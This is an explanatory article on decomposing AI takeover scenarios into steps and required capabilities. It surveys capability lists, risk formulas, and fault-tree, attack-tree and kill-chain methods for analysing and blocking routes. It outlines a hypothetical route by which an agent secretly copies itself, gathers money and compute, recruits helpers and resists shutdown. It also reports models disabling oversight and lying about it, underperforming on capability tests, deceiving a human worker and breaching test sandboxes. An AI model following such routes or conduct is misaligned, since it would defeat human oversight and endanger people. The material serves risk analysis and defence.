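# Breaking AI takeover scenarios into component tasks and required capabilities

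## What it means to decompose a takeover scenario

An AI takeover is a hypothetical outcome in which AI systems, rather than humans, decide what happens to humanity, and humans cannot reverse this. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener each voiced a version of this worry in the early decades of computing. Writers usually present a takeover as a story that begins with one or more AI systems and ends when nobody can switch them off. Such a story is hard to judge as a whole, because how gripping or absurd it seems doesn't show how likely it is or what would prevent it.

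To decompose a takeover scenario, an analyst divides it into steps or conditions, such as getting money or persuading people to help, and examines them one at a time. The analyst then has to combine the findings into a judgment about the whole scenario, which is harder than examining the parts.

Experts disagree widely on that verdict. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 specialists, says that some experts consider human extinction a plausible result. Others hold that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The report traces the dispute to disagreements about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. Decomposing a scenario at least lets the two sides identify which of these they disagree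 about.

### Takeover, loss of control and extinction

Most takeover scenarios start with a misaligned AI system, one that pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. Takeover is the extreme form of loss of control, the wider class of cases in which people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system.

Definitions of loss of control vary in breadth. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for developers of the most advanced models, includes risks from people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Bengio and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which the systems must operate outside anyone's control and regaining control must be impossible or extremely costly. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a real incident in which a coding system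 wiped a production database despite instructions to change nothing. The incident fits a literal reading of the Commission's definition but not the stricter one, because people regained control easily.

Stix and colleagues prefer to grade loss of control by how much harm it does and how hard the harm is to interrupt. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that met at least one official definition of loss of control, but could put an economic figure on only 12. Eight of those describe great damage that people can eventually contain, which falls short of takeover, and the other four end in human extinction.

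Extinction and takeover are nonetheless different. A world in which people survive but decide nothing plainly counts as a takeover, but it is hard to place in the scheme of Stix and colleagues, who use extinction as the standard example of their top grade and leave human disempowerment out of their scope. Extinction can also happen without a takeover. For example, a terrorist group could engineer a pandemic with an AI system's help and kill everyone, even though no AI system ever held power.

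That last case is malicious use, which Bengio and colleagues treat as a separate category of risk. They point out that the categories overlap somewhat, since a person could deliberately instruct a system to undermine human control. Some of the required skills are also the same. The ability to break into computer networks matters whether a criminal directs the system or a misaligned system acts unprompted, so one test can cover both. The defences overlap much less, since training a model to refuse criminal requests does little against a model that acts without any request.

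### Fast takeovers by one system, slow ones by many

Clarke and Martin (2021), in *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios*, compared seven prominent scenarios and found that three variables are enough to tell them apart. The first is speed, by which they mean whether AI abilities jump suddenly, much faster than past progress would suggest. The second is the number of systems that take over. The third is alignment, meaning which unintended aims the systems pursue and how the systems acquired those aims. Speed and number vary independently across the seven scenarios.

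| | One system takes over | Many systems take over |
|---|---|---|
| **Sudden jump in abilities** | Brain in a box | Flash economy |
| **Incremental progress** | Soft takeoff leading to decisive strategic advantage | What failure looks like, parts 1 and 2; Another (outer) alignment failure story; Production web |

In the classic scenario, "brain in a box", a single system rapidly becomes far more intelligent than people at every task, in a world otherwise much like today's, and nobody can stop it after that. The first part of "What failure looks like", by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, describes the opposite case. Companies and governments hand more and more work to many AI systems, which pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want, such as fewer *reported* crimes. People gradually lose control, with no single moment at which the loss becomes irreversible. The "soft takeoff" scenario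 mixes the two. Many systems share the economy until one of them buys more computing hardware, improves itself and pulls ahead of the rest.

These stories cover only some of the ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Clarke and Martin cite a survey in which leading AI safety and governance researchers assigned about half of the probability of such a catastrophe to "Brain in a box" and the two parts of "What failure looks like" combined. The researchers assigned about a quarter to war and misuse, and the remaining quarter to "other" scenarios.

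What there is to decompose depends on the type of scenario. In a brain-in-a-box scenario, the system starts with almost nothing and must gain money, access and influence through its own skill. In gradual scenarios, people do much of this work when they buy the systems, connect them to factories and banks, and stop checking the results. The systems then need almost no skill at seizing power, and the main thing to explain is why people carry on. Bengio and colleagues call loss of control through over-reliance passive, and limit their analysis to the active kind, in which AI systems undermine control. Dividing a scenario into AI skills works much better for the active kind.

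The type of misalignment also affects which tasks a takeover requires. Clarke and Martin distinguish outer misalignment, where the training objective itself rewards the wrong thing, from inner misalignment, where the system acquires an aim other than the one its training rewarded. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment illustrating each. In the first, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers more correct. In the second, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place, then moved the coin, and the agent went to the old place. If powerful outer-misaligned systems aim to make the world look good on some set of measurements, they must keep those measurements looking good throughout the takeover. Powerful inner-misaligned systems with an unrelated aim need only prevent people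 from taking back control. Clarke and Martin expect the point of no return to come sooner with inner misalignment because the systems have less to do and need less skill to do it.

### From a list of abilities to a sequence of steps

A subtask is one thing that must be done for a scenario to go through, and a route is a set of subtasks that together suffice for the outcome. A scenario may have several routes. Here is an invented one, for an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step work with software tools) employed inside a company:

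1. The agent starts copies of itself that nobody has authorised.
2. The copies obtain money and computing power.
3. They win the help of people, some of whom may not know whom they are helping.
4. They resist attempts to shut them down.
5. They gain control of institutions, until humans can no longer take it back.

The first step is the least speculative. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, studied it for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI participated and gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR wrote in its *Progress Report* (2026) that agents at work inside AI companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. This finding covers only starting a minimal deployment, which is step 1, and leaves the other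 four steps open.

Several official bodies publish lists of abilities such as planning, deception, persuasion and self-copying. The order of such a list is arbitrary, and a tester can check each entry separately. The five steps, however, form a sequence in which each step starts from the situation that earlier steps produced. Money from step 2 can pay the helpers in step 3, or a helper may come first and open the bank account that step 2 needs. Some abilities also recur, since persuasion serves steps 3 and 5, and concealment matters from the beginning until the copies can survive discovery.

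A system could do well on every capability on the list and still fail to carry out the whole sequence. An agent that wins over a stranger in a ten-minute conversation may be unable to maintain forty such relationships for half a year while moving its copies between data centres. Bengio and colleagues say that loss of control would require several capabilities in combination, in sequence, over long periods and in real-world conditions. In February 2026 they judged that systems could not yet combine capabilities this way. A list may also include an ability that some routes to takeover don't require. Self-replication is regularly listed, but Stix and colleagues report that researchers disagree about whether it is strictly necessary even for the risks usually classed under self-replication.

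The task in the computing power part of step 2 is fairly clear. Someone has to provide machines on which the copies can run, and keep providing them. The remaining questions are what skill and access this takes, and what aim would lead someone to do it.

The skill is a capability, which is what a system can do when it tries and has the means. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) includes a philosopher's version of this definition, in which a system has the capability to do X exactly when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". For step 2, the relevant capabilities might be earning money through online work, dealing with a cloud provider and passing an identity check. Models could not reliably pass the identity check in the tests that Bengio and colleagues reviewed.

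Access means affordances, the tools, permissions, accounts and resources that a system's surroundings give it. Stix and colleagues treat permissions separately from affordances, so an agent may have a working connection to a social media site but no authorisation to post there. Access can substitute for skill. If the company has already let its agent create cloud accounts and manage the passwords, the agent may never face the identity check, and step 2 becomes close to routine.

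The aim is a matter of propensity (what a system tends to do) rather than capability (what it can do). An agent may be able to rent extra machines but never do so unless its task calls for it. Another agent might rent them without being asked, because its training rewarded acquiring resources or because more computing power is useful for whatever unintended aim it has. A low score on a capability test can reflect either a lack of skill or a tendency to hide it. In some experiments that Bengio and colleagues describe, models scored lower than usual on such tests after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions on their use.

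### What a decomposition is for

People decompose takeover scenarios for three purposes: to estimate the risk, to choose what to test and to choose where to intervene. The European Commission's code gives the developers who sign it a separate duty for each purpose: to estimate the probability and severity of harm, to evaluate their models, and to put safety and security measures in place. The code also requires decomposition itself, which it calls "risk modelling", by having developers specify the pathways by which a risk might come about. The three purposes are worth distinguishing because each requires the decomposition to be complete in a different respect.

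An estimate of risk needs all the routes that carry real weight, and on each route all the steps that could really fail. The probability of the five-step route is a product:

P(route) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × P(4 given 1 to 3) × P(5 given 1 to 4)

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five factors is one half. The route then has a probability of 1 in 32, or about 3 per cent. If the analyst has overlooked a sixth necessary step, also with a chance of one half, the true figure is half as large. If the analyst has instead overlooked a second, independent route that is equally likely, the true total is about 6 per cent. Missing steps make an estimate too high, while missing routes make it too low, and the two errors may not cancel. Each factor must also be the chance of completing a step given that the earlier steps succeeded. An agent that has completed steps 1 to 3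 is probably unusually capable, so it has a better chance at step 4 than an average agent, and multiplying average chances gives an estimate that is too low.

To show that a system cannot yet follow a route, a tester needs only one indispensable subtask that the system tries and fails, and can leave the other steps vague. The tester needs such a subtask for every route. An agent's inability to win human help rules out the five-step route, but not a route that needs no human helpers. If the agent succeeds at the subtask, the tester has to go on to the others, because success at one subtask is no evidence that the agent can complete the whole route.

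Intervening requires even less knowledge of skills and probabilities, and Stix and colleagues build their case on this. Researchers have not agreed which capabilities loss of control requires, which smaller skills make them up, or at what level they become dangerous. Stix and colleagues want policymakers to act anyway on things people already decide: where to deploy a system, which affordances to give it, and what to let it do with them. In the invented company, managers could remove the agent's ability to open cloud accounts, which would immediately make step 2 harder regardless of the agent's skill or what steps 3 to 5 would have looked like. The managers would need a full list of ways around that barrier, such as the company's own servers, a customer's account or an employee willing to help. The employee is the difficult one to guard against. Stix and colleagues expect that much more advanced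 systems may persuade people to grant them more access, or get past the restrictions in ways nobody can now foresee. They also expect commercial and strategic pressure to loosen the restrictions, because an agent with less access is less useful.

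## Lists of the capabilities a takeover would need

No AI system has ever taken over, so authors list the required capabilities either by reasoning backwards from an imagined takeover or by collecting what others have proposed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wanted his list to explain how a single machine could overpower everyone, while later authors wanted to decide which tests to run on a new model or how worried to be about existing ones.

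### Bostrom's six superpowers

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom named six "cognitive superpowers" that would be particularly important to an AI system trying to take control of the world. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 8* (2014), a reading-group summary of the chapter, gives the strategic use of each:

- Intelligence amplification: the system raises its own intelligence.
- Strategizing: it achieves distant goals and overcomes opposition.
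- Social manipulation: it escapes human control, wins support and steers people towards the actions it wants.
- Hacking: it steals hardware, money and infrastructure, and has another way to escape human control.
- Technology research: it creates military force, surveillance or space transport.
- Economic productivity: it earns money to spend on the takeover.

The six superpowers fit Bostrom's four-phase takeover scenario. Researchers build a "seed AI" that increasingly helps to improve itself. It then becomes the main contributor to its own improvement and perhaps develops any superpowers it still lacks. Next it prepares in secret, pretending to be friendly and escaping human control if it needs to. Finally it acts openly, perhaps starting by killing people to remove opposition.

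A skill counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilization, so the threshold rises as the rest of the world improves. An AI system that hacks better than any human team might still lack the hacking superpower, because the world's security staff and their software could together outmatch it.

Bostrom opens the chapter with an analogy to humans, who he argues dominate the planet because their cognitive functions go slightly beyond those of other animals. The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that a much larger increase in brain size and complexity came before humans appeared and brought no comparable gain in power. If Davis is right, a system that amplifies its intelligence may gain much less power than Bostrom supposes. The objection applies less to hacking or earning money, because stolen hardware and money are useful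 whether or not the analogy holds.

A system may not need all six capabilities. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, warned that analysts who look only for superintelligence could miss a "dumb" AI that has just the capabilities crucial for a takeover. He focused on social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare, but added that others no doubt exist. His list is less useful for studying takeover than for studying mass destruction, because he chose these three for the damage they could do and also considered catastrophes that kill ten million people or more without any takeover.

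Sotala also asked how good a system would have to be at each skill, and concluded that this depends on the circumstances. The skill in biological attack needed to pose a danger, for example, depends on how well the world can defend itself. A person with ordinary human intelligence could start a world war if authorised to launch a nuclear arsenal.

### Lists made for testing models

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) listed nine dangerous capabilities: cyber-offense, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness and self-proliferation. The team, which included researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, wanted developers to test models for these capabilities before and during training, and again before release.

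Political strategy means the social modelling and planning needed to gain influence where many actors compete. Situational awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is a model and to distinguish between training, testing and use, so that it can behave differently in each. Self-proliferation covers breaking out of the local environment, earning revenue, using it to buy cloud computing and running many other AI systems.

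Shevlane and colleagues were looking for "extreme" harm from misuse or misalignment, such as tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or severe disruption of the social and political order. Takeover was only one of the outcomes they had in mind. This helps explain why their list includes weapons, which would be as useful to a terrorist as to a misaligned system. Most of the nine capabilities are offensive skills, but situational awareness is included because it would help a misaligned system evade oversight.

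"Model evaluation for extreme risks" describes its list of dangerous capabilities as non-exhaustive. The list omits general skills such as browsing the internet and understanding text, though these could matter too. The paper also notes that a model need not have every capability itself, since a user, hired workers or other AI systems could supply the missing ones. Its rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its mix of capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming misuse or misalignment. It leaves open which mixes would be enough, for further research to determine.

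The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) collects ten "control-undermining capabilities" that researchers, often at leading AI companies, had proposed. Bengio and colleagues cut the list to seven in its 2026 successor: agentic capabilities (acting, planning and using tools without supervision), deception, theory of mind (inferring what people believe and want), situational awareness, oversight evasion, persuasion, and autonomous replication and adaptation. They replaced "scheming" with "oversight evasion" and dropped AI development, offensive cyber capabilities, and general research and development.

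Bengio and colleagues describe their table as a selection in its caption, so the omission of those three does not mean they had stopped mattering. In the same chapter, Bengio and colleagues write that a system trying to stay in operation would need ways to deter or prevent people from regaining control, and give offensive capabilities as an example. They also say that automating AI research could accelerate loss of control.

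Other documents have restored some of the missing items or dropped different ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites the International AI Safety Report for a list that includes cyber attacks, AI research, and earning or seizing money and computing power. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' opinions, has a risk category that repeats eight of the nine capabilities listed by Shevlane and colleagues but omits long-horizon planning, which is the most essential capability for a takeover on most accounts. Editing can affect which capabilities appear on a list as much as evidence does.

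In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) extracted eight properties from published threat models, which are accounts of how an AI system might cause harm. The properties are agency, autonomous replication, goal misgeneralization, persuasion, reward hacking, self-preservation, situational awareness and strategic deception. The researchers then graded the quality of the evidence in 19 studies of these properties, which covered systems available up to mid-2025.

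Six of the eight properties were graded "weakly plausible", which means that the evidence supports the property but has serious limitations, not that the property is improbable. For autonomous replication, one study supported the property and one counted against it. Situational awareness was graded "weakly implausible", even though Bengio and colleagues say that leading models are starting to show instances of it reliably. Part of the disagreement is over whether a model's correct answers about itself show awareness, because the model may be repeating memorised text. Uuk and colleagues also report that stricter scoring would change the grade to "highly implausible", while more generous scoring could change it to "weakly plausible".

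### Baum's risk analysis

In *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* (2024), Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, used Bostrom's six capabilities to judge whether the language models of the time could take over. He dropped the requirement that a system outmatch the rest of civilization, and he broadened some of the capabilities to cover gradual takeovers by many systems. For example, economic productivity includes automating the economy until it no longer needs people.

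To these Baum added a seventh characteristic, dangerous goals. A system has it if achieving its goals would mean taking over the world and using that control in a catastrophic way. Catastrophe could be the aim itself or a by-product of some other aim. Numbering the characteristics C1 to C7, he wrote the risk as:

R = P_T(C1…C6) × P_K(C7)

R is the risk of a takeover catastrophe from a particular AI system or group of systems. P_T is the probability that the system is able to take over, which depends on the six capabilities. P_K is the probability that a catastrophic takeover follows if the system has that ability. In a hypothetical example, if a system has a 2 per cent chance of being able to take over, and a system with that ability would cause a catastrophe half the time, the risk is 1 per cent. R can never be larger than P_T, so if P_T is tiny, the risk is tiny whatever the system's goals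 are. This helps because researchers can observe what a model does much more easily than its ultimate goals.

Baum left the form of P_T open, rather than multiplying a separate probability for each of the six capabilities, because the capabilities interact. A system that can manipulate an employee may get into a computer network without much technical skill, and profits from ordinary work can pay for almost everything else. Multiplying would treat every capability as necessary, but Baum warned that the seven characteristics may be neither necessary nor sufficient for takeover. A system might not need to hack if people gave it the passwords, and a system with all seven might still lack something that nobody has thought to list.

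Baum nearly made an exception for strategizing because he found it difficult to imagine a takeover without it. He compared his seven characteristics with other authors' work and found that they all fit. The planning and language skills in researcher Andrew Critch's gradual scenario correspond to strategizing, social manipulation and economic productivity. Joe Carlsmith's 2022 list covers every capability except intelligence amplification. Later work by Carlsmith and by Richard Ngo and colleagues emphasises strategizing, social manipulation and dangerous goals.

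Strategizing and social manipulation appear in all of these lists, and Baum suggested that they may be especially important. The agreement between the lists is weaker evidence than it seems, because they come from one small literature and are based on similar scenarios. Baum deliberately kept his descriptions short, because a fuller specification of a system that could take over might help someone build one.

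The two factors in the formula are harder to separate than they appear. Baum considered the hopeful possibility that language models only match patterns in text and have no understanding of an outside world. Such a model might never think of escaping to acquire more resources, which would make P_K low. But he pointed out that it may also be incapable of taking over. Reassuring evidence about the goals of weak models is therefore a poor guide to P_K for a model that is capable of it.

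### How the models of 2024 compared

Baum found traces of each of the six capabilities. For intelligence amplification, he cited two experiments. In one, researchers had a model generate answers to existing questions, including word problems in mathematics and science, then used the answers to make it better at such questions. In the other, models generated a million programming problems with solutions and became better at coding after training on them. The gains stayed within those subjects, and human researchers with large computing budgets were still driving progress in the field. Baum said he would be much more concerned if existing language models were doing most of the leading research on language models.

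Models were weakest at strategizing. When researchers asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for sentences that still make sense with their words in reverse order, it offered "We need both to survive", which becomes "Survive to both need we". Baum also cited similar failures on other planning tasks, which matter because a word puzzle is weak evidence of whether a model can outmanoeuvre opponents over months. Some models had produced text about avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources, but they might have been imitating their training data.

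The models did better at social manipulation. One model got a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs, by claiming to be a person with impaired vision. More advanced models were also more successful in a game where one player secretly kills the others while they try to identify the killer. But Baum noted that models often made up facts or missed the point. For example, when asked for managerial advice on creating a new universe, ChatGPT gave tips suited to running a small business.

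People were already using models for hacking and scientific research, but only as tools. Baum saw a large gap between helping a human attacker and carrying out an attack independently, and a similar gap in research. Meta had withdrawn its scientific model Galactica after three days because it invented false science. The most capable research models were specialised, which made them less useful for anything else a takeover might require. Models made workers more productive, especially less skilled ones, and could perhaps earn some income. But the models were too unreliable to run an economy without people, and the companies selling them were losing money.

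Baum concluded that current models had a low, perhaps very low, probability of being able to take over. GCRI's *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, his institute's summary of the paper, says models fell particularly short on intelligence amplification, strategizing, hacking and technology research. He did not set the probability at zero because researchers might have overlooked some capabilities or be wrong about which ones a takeover needs, and because models might be hiding what they can do.

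### What evidence from 2026 has changed

Hacking has changed most. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in 2026 agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into companies' systems from test environments that were supposed to be secure, so the gap Baum described between a tool and an independent attacker no longer holds in the same form. The US government had already asked Anthropic to restrict access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their cyber capabilities, according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). It later asked OpenAI to limit the first preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners while assessments went on.

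Most of the evidence on strategizing comes from long tasks. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The length of task that agents can handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Developers have since released stronger models, so these figures understate what agents can now do. They also measure something narrower than strategizing, because a programming task has no intelligent opponent.

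Bengio and colleagues note progress on intelligence amplification in AI's ability to automate AI research, which bears directly on the warning sign Baum named. On social manipulation, they report that AI-generated content can influence people as effectively as human-written content in experiments. They also describe laboratory tests in which models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms, then made false statements about it.

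AI has advanced in technology research since Galactica. Bengio and colleagues say that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. In July 2026, Hiscott and colleagues reported on an AI-assisted solution to a long-standing open problem in mathematics. Neither case shows a system developing technology to gain power for itself, which is what Baum meant by "technology research."

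Economic productivity has grown, mostly benefiting the people and firms that use the systems. Bengio and colleagues report gains of 15 to 30 per cent in most real-world experiments. National studies in the United States and Denmark found no effect on overall employment, so an economy that could run without people was still a long way off at the time.

Dangerous goals were the hardest item to judge in 2024, and there is now some evidence from outside the laboratory. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the United Nations, examined the breach by OpenAI's agents. The panel concluded that today's training can leave agents with aims nobody gave them, and can lead them to knowingly break safety rules and hide what they have done. This weakens the hope that language models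 have no notion of a world outside their text. It does not show that any model has a goal that would require taking over the world, and the panel did not predict a severe loss of control.

In 2024, models fell far short of what a takeover would need in four capabilities. The gap is now clearly smaller in two of them, hacking and strategizing. The conclusion that models fall well short of takeover was about GPT-4 and its contemporaries, so judging current models requires a new comparison.

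### The lists side by side

The table groups the items from four lists by what the AI system does. The first six rows in the Baum column also cover Bostrom's superpowers. "Part of" means that the ability appears in the description of another item.

| What the system does | Baum | Shevlane and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues | Uuk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improves itself or builds other AI systems | Intelligence amplification | AI development | – | – |
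| Plans and pursues distant goals | Strategizing | Long-horizon planning | Agentic capabilities | Agency |
| Influences people | Social manipulation | Deception; persuasion and manipulation; political strategy | Deception; theory of mind; persuasion | Strategic deception; persuasion |
| Breaks into computers | Hacking | Cyber-offense | – | – |
| Invents technology or weapons | Technology research | Weapons acquisition | – | – |
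| Earns money | Economic productivity | Part of self-proliferation | – | – |
| Copies itself | Part of intelligence amplification | Self-proliferation | Autonomous replication and adaptation | Autonomous replication |
| Understands its own situation | Part of strategizing | Situational awareness | Situational awareness | Situational awareness |
| Evades monitoring | Part of social manipulation and hacking | Part of cyber-offense and self-proliferation | Oversight evasion | Part of strategic deception |
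| Has unintended or dangerous aims | Dangerous goals | – | – | Goal misgeneralization; reward hacking; self-preservation |

All four lists have separate entries for planning and for influencing people. All four also include copying and situational awareness, though Baum folds them into broader items. Only Baum and Shevlane et al. list breaking into computers, improving AI systems and inventing technology. Their lists describe how a system could gain power over the world, whereas the other two focus more on how a system could escape its developers' control. A list focused on escape can leave out weapons and money because developers could lose control of a system long before it rules anything.

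The row for aims reflects different choices about whether to include aims in a list of capabilities. Shevlane and colleagues assign aims to a separate set of tests, and Bengio and colleagues discuss them as a separate factor. Uuk and colleagues include three in their list but concede that capabilities are sometimes difficult to separate from propensities. Self-preservation, for example, requires both a tendency to resist shutdown and some skill at doing so.

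The lists divide similar abilities differently, so the number of items a system satisfies means very little. A system that is superb at handling people and poor at everything else would have one of the six capabilities on Baum's list, three of the nine on the list by Shevlane and colleagues, and three of the seven on the list by Bengio and colleagues. Combining several abilities into one item has the opposite effect and lowers the count. The description of self-proliferation includes exploiting a software flaw, winning over an engineer, earning revenue and running many AI systems, which would fall under four separate items on Baum's list.

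The lists also differ on whether their items are necessary. Uuk and colleagues say that the threat models identify their eight properties as necessary contributors to loss of control, though nobody knows whether the eight together would be sufficient. Baum does not claim that the listed items are even necessary. A developer whose model fails a persuasion test can rule out every route to takeover on that basis only if persuasion is necessary.

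## Fault trees, attack trees and kill chains

Whether a takeover requires persuasion, or any other ability, depends on how its steps fit together, which a list does not show. Engineers and computer security specialists use diagrams to show this, and AI risk researchers have borrowed three kinds. A fault tree traces an accident back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. An attack tree works back from an attacker's goal to the combinations of actions that could achieve it. A kill chain sets out the stages of an attack in order, on the assumption that stopping any one stage stops the attack.

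### Fault trees and minimal cut sets

Fault trees began in the American missile programme. Boeing, which later applied them to the Minuteman nuclear missile, dates the idea to 1962 at Bell Telephone Laboratories. According to *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), an early calculation for the Apollo project gave such a low chance of bringing astronauts safely back from the Moon that it put NASA off quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first large-scale application, a study of reactor accidents, in 1975. Its 1981 manual, *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues), developed from a training course for its staff and contractors.

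To build a fault tree, an analyst starts with one unwanted outcome, the "top event", and looks for its immediate causes, then for the causes of each cause, stopping at "basic events" that need no further breakdown. Logic gates connect the levels. The event above an AND gate happens only if all the events below it happen, while the event above an OR gate happens if at least one does.

Stamatelatos and colleagues illustrate the gates with a pipe that runs from a water source through two valves. An OR gate fits the top event "no water arrives", because a dry source or a blockage in either valve is enough to cause it. An AND gate fits the top event "water arrives when it shouldn't", because the source must release water and both valves must let it through. Each outcome therefore needs its own tree, which includes only the causes that the analyst considers realistic.

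A cut set is a combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event, and it is minimal if every event in it is needed. In a takeover tree, each minimal cut set is a route to takeover with no unnecessary subtasks. An ability is necessary for takeover exactly when every minimal cut set requires it.

In an invented example, an outcome requires a first step, s, followed either by both a and b or by c alone. The minimal cut sets are {s, a, b} and {s, c}. Suppose that s, a and b each have a probability of 0.5, that c has a probability of 0.2, and that the steps are independent, so that success at one says nothing about success at another. Then:

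P(a and b) = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

P(a and b, or c) = 0.25 + 0.2 − (0.25 × 0.2) = 0.40

P(outcome) = 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.20

The subtraction in the second line avoids double-counting cases in which both alternatives succeed. Engineers often skip it and add up the probabilities of the minimal cut sets, which here gives 0.125 + 0.10 = 0.225. The resulting error is small when the events are as rare as valve failures, but it grows as the steps become more likely.

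Now suppose that the same skill determines whether a and b succeed. Step a might be persuading an engineer and step b persuading a supplier, and any system persuasive enough to succeed at one also succeeds at the other. The probability of "a and b" is then 0.5 instead of 0.25, and the probability of the outcome rises to 0.30, even though no individual step is more likely. The table shows what happens when a defender makes one of the steps impossible.

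| Step blocked | Probability if a and b are independent | Probability if one skill drives a and b |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| c | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| a or b | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| s | 0 | 0 |

Blocking s closes both routes. If a defender can't block s, blocking a is far better than blocking c when a and b depend on the same skill. A defender who assumes independence will see little difference between the two options.

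Dependence between steps can also lower the probability of the outcome. If c relies on the same skill, so that it succeeds only when a and b do, it no longer adds a separate route to the outcome, and the probability falls from 0.30 to 0.25. In general, when steps succeed or fail together, an AND gate is more likely to be satisfied and an OR gate is less likely to be.

Engineers call this problem common-cause failure. In an example from Stamatelatos and colleagues, a system fails only if three identical components, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, all fail. If the failures are independent, the system fails one time in a billion. If 1 per cent of component failures come from a cause that affects all three, such as a manufacturing defect, the system fails about one time in 100,000, or 10,000 times as often.

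Dependence of this kind is probably strong in AI systems, because one model supplies the skill for many steps. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that is good at writing malicious software and is therefore likely to be good at evading detection too. The paper reports that most current models of AI risk assume independence, and that this is rarely justified. Measuring the dependence between every pair of quantities is laborious, since five quantities form ten pairs and ten form 45.

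### Attack trees and kill chains

An attack tree resembles a fault tree, but it breaks down an attacker's goal instead of an accidental failure. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), a survey of such diagrams, credits Weiss with the first "threat tree". The security specialist Bruce Schneier explained attack trees for a wide audience in *Attack Trees* (1999). In his example, a burglar who wants to open a safe can pick the lock, cut the safe open, learn the combination or arrange beforehand for someone to install the safe badly. An OR gate connects these options because any one of them is enough. Overhearing the combination requires an AND gate because the burglar must both listen in and get the owner to say it aloud.

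An attack tree doesn't need probabilities. Schneier also labels steps as possible or impossible, or by price. With prices, an AND gate costs the sum of its steps, and an OR gate costs as much as its cheapest alternative, because the attacker chooses among them. In one version of the safe example, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the owner raises that person's pay until a bribe would cost $80,000, the price of opening the safe rises only to $60,000, because the burglar can hire thugs to make threats instead.

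An attack tree is useful only with knowledge of the attacker. Bored students probably won't use bribery or blackmail, so the analyst can rule out more branches for them than for organised crime. If the attacker is a misaligned AI system, the analyst has to guess its skills and aims, which may change with the next model.

The term "kill chain" comes from US military doctrine for finding and striking a target, in which any one deficiency interrupts the whole process. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011), a paper from the defence company Lockheed Martin, applied the idea to intruders in computer networks. The paper's kill chain has seven stages, from studying the target, through gaining and keeping access, to carrying out the intruder's goal. In fault-tree terms, a kill chain is a single AND gate with its steps in a fixed order. It has only one minimal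 cut set, so blocking any stage stops the attack unless the attacker has another route.

Hutchins and colleagues argue that persistent intruders have no inherent advantage over defenders. Intruders try repeatedly and reuse tools to save effort, so defenders can learn from each failed attempt. In their illustration of three attempts over seven months, the intruders reuse a previously unknown software flaw in the second attempt but change how they deliver the attack. The defenders have at least one effective block in place each time. The argument applies only partly to AI takeover, because defenders could learn a great deal from a failed attempt to start unauthorised copies but could not improve their defences after a takeover.

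Researchers already use kill chains to analyze AI-assisted attacks. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) drew on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, and used the stages of the kill chain to look for places where AI would remove a serious obstacle. To cover attacks on AI agents, *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) adds a sixth stage to five from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of methods that human intruders have used. In the sixth stage, the attacker changes what the agent believes about its situation so that it misuses its own tools.

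### ASI-PATH, a fault tree for superintelligence

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) applies fault trees to the classic scenario of a rapidly improving machine. Its model, ASI-PATH, concerns artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. It covers only ASI produced by "takeoff", in which a seed AI builds better successors, which build better ones in turn.

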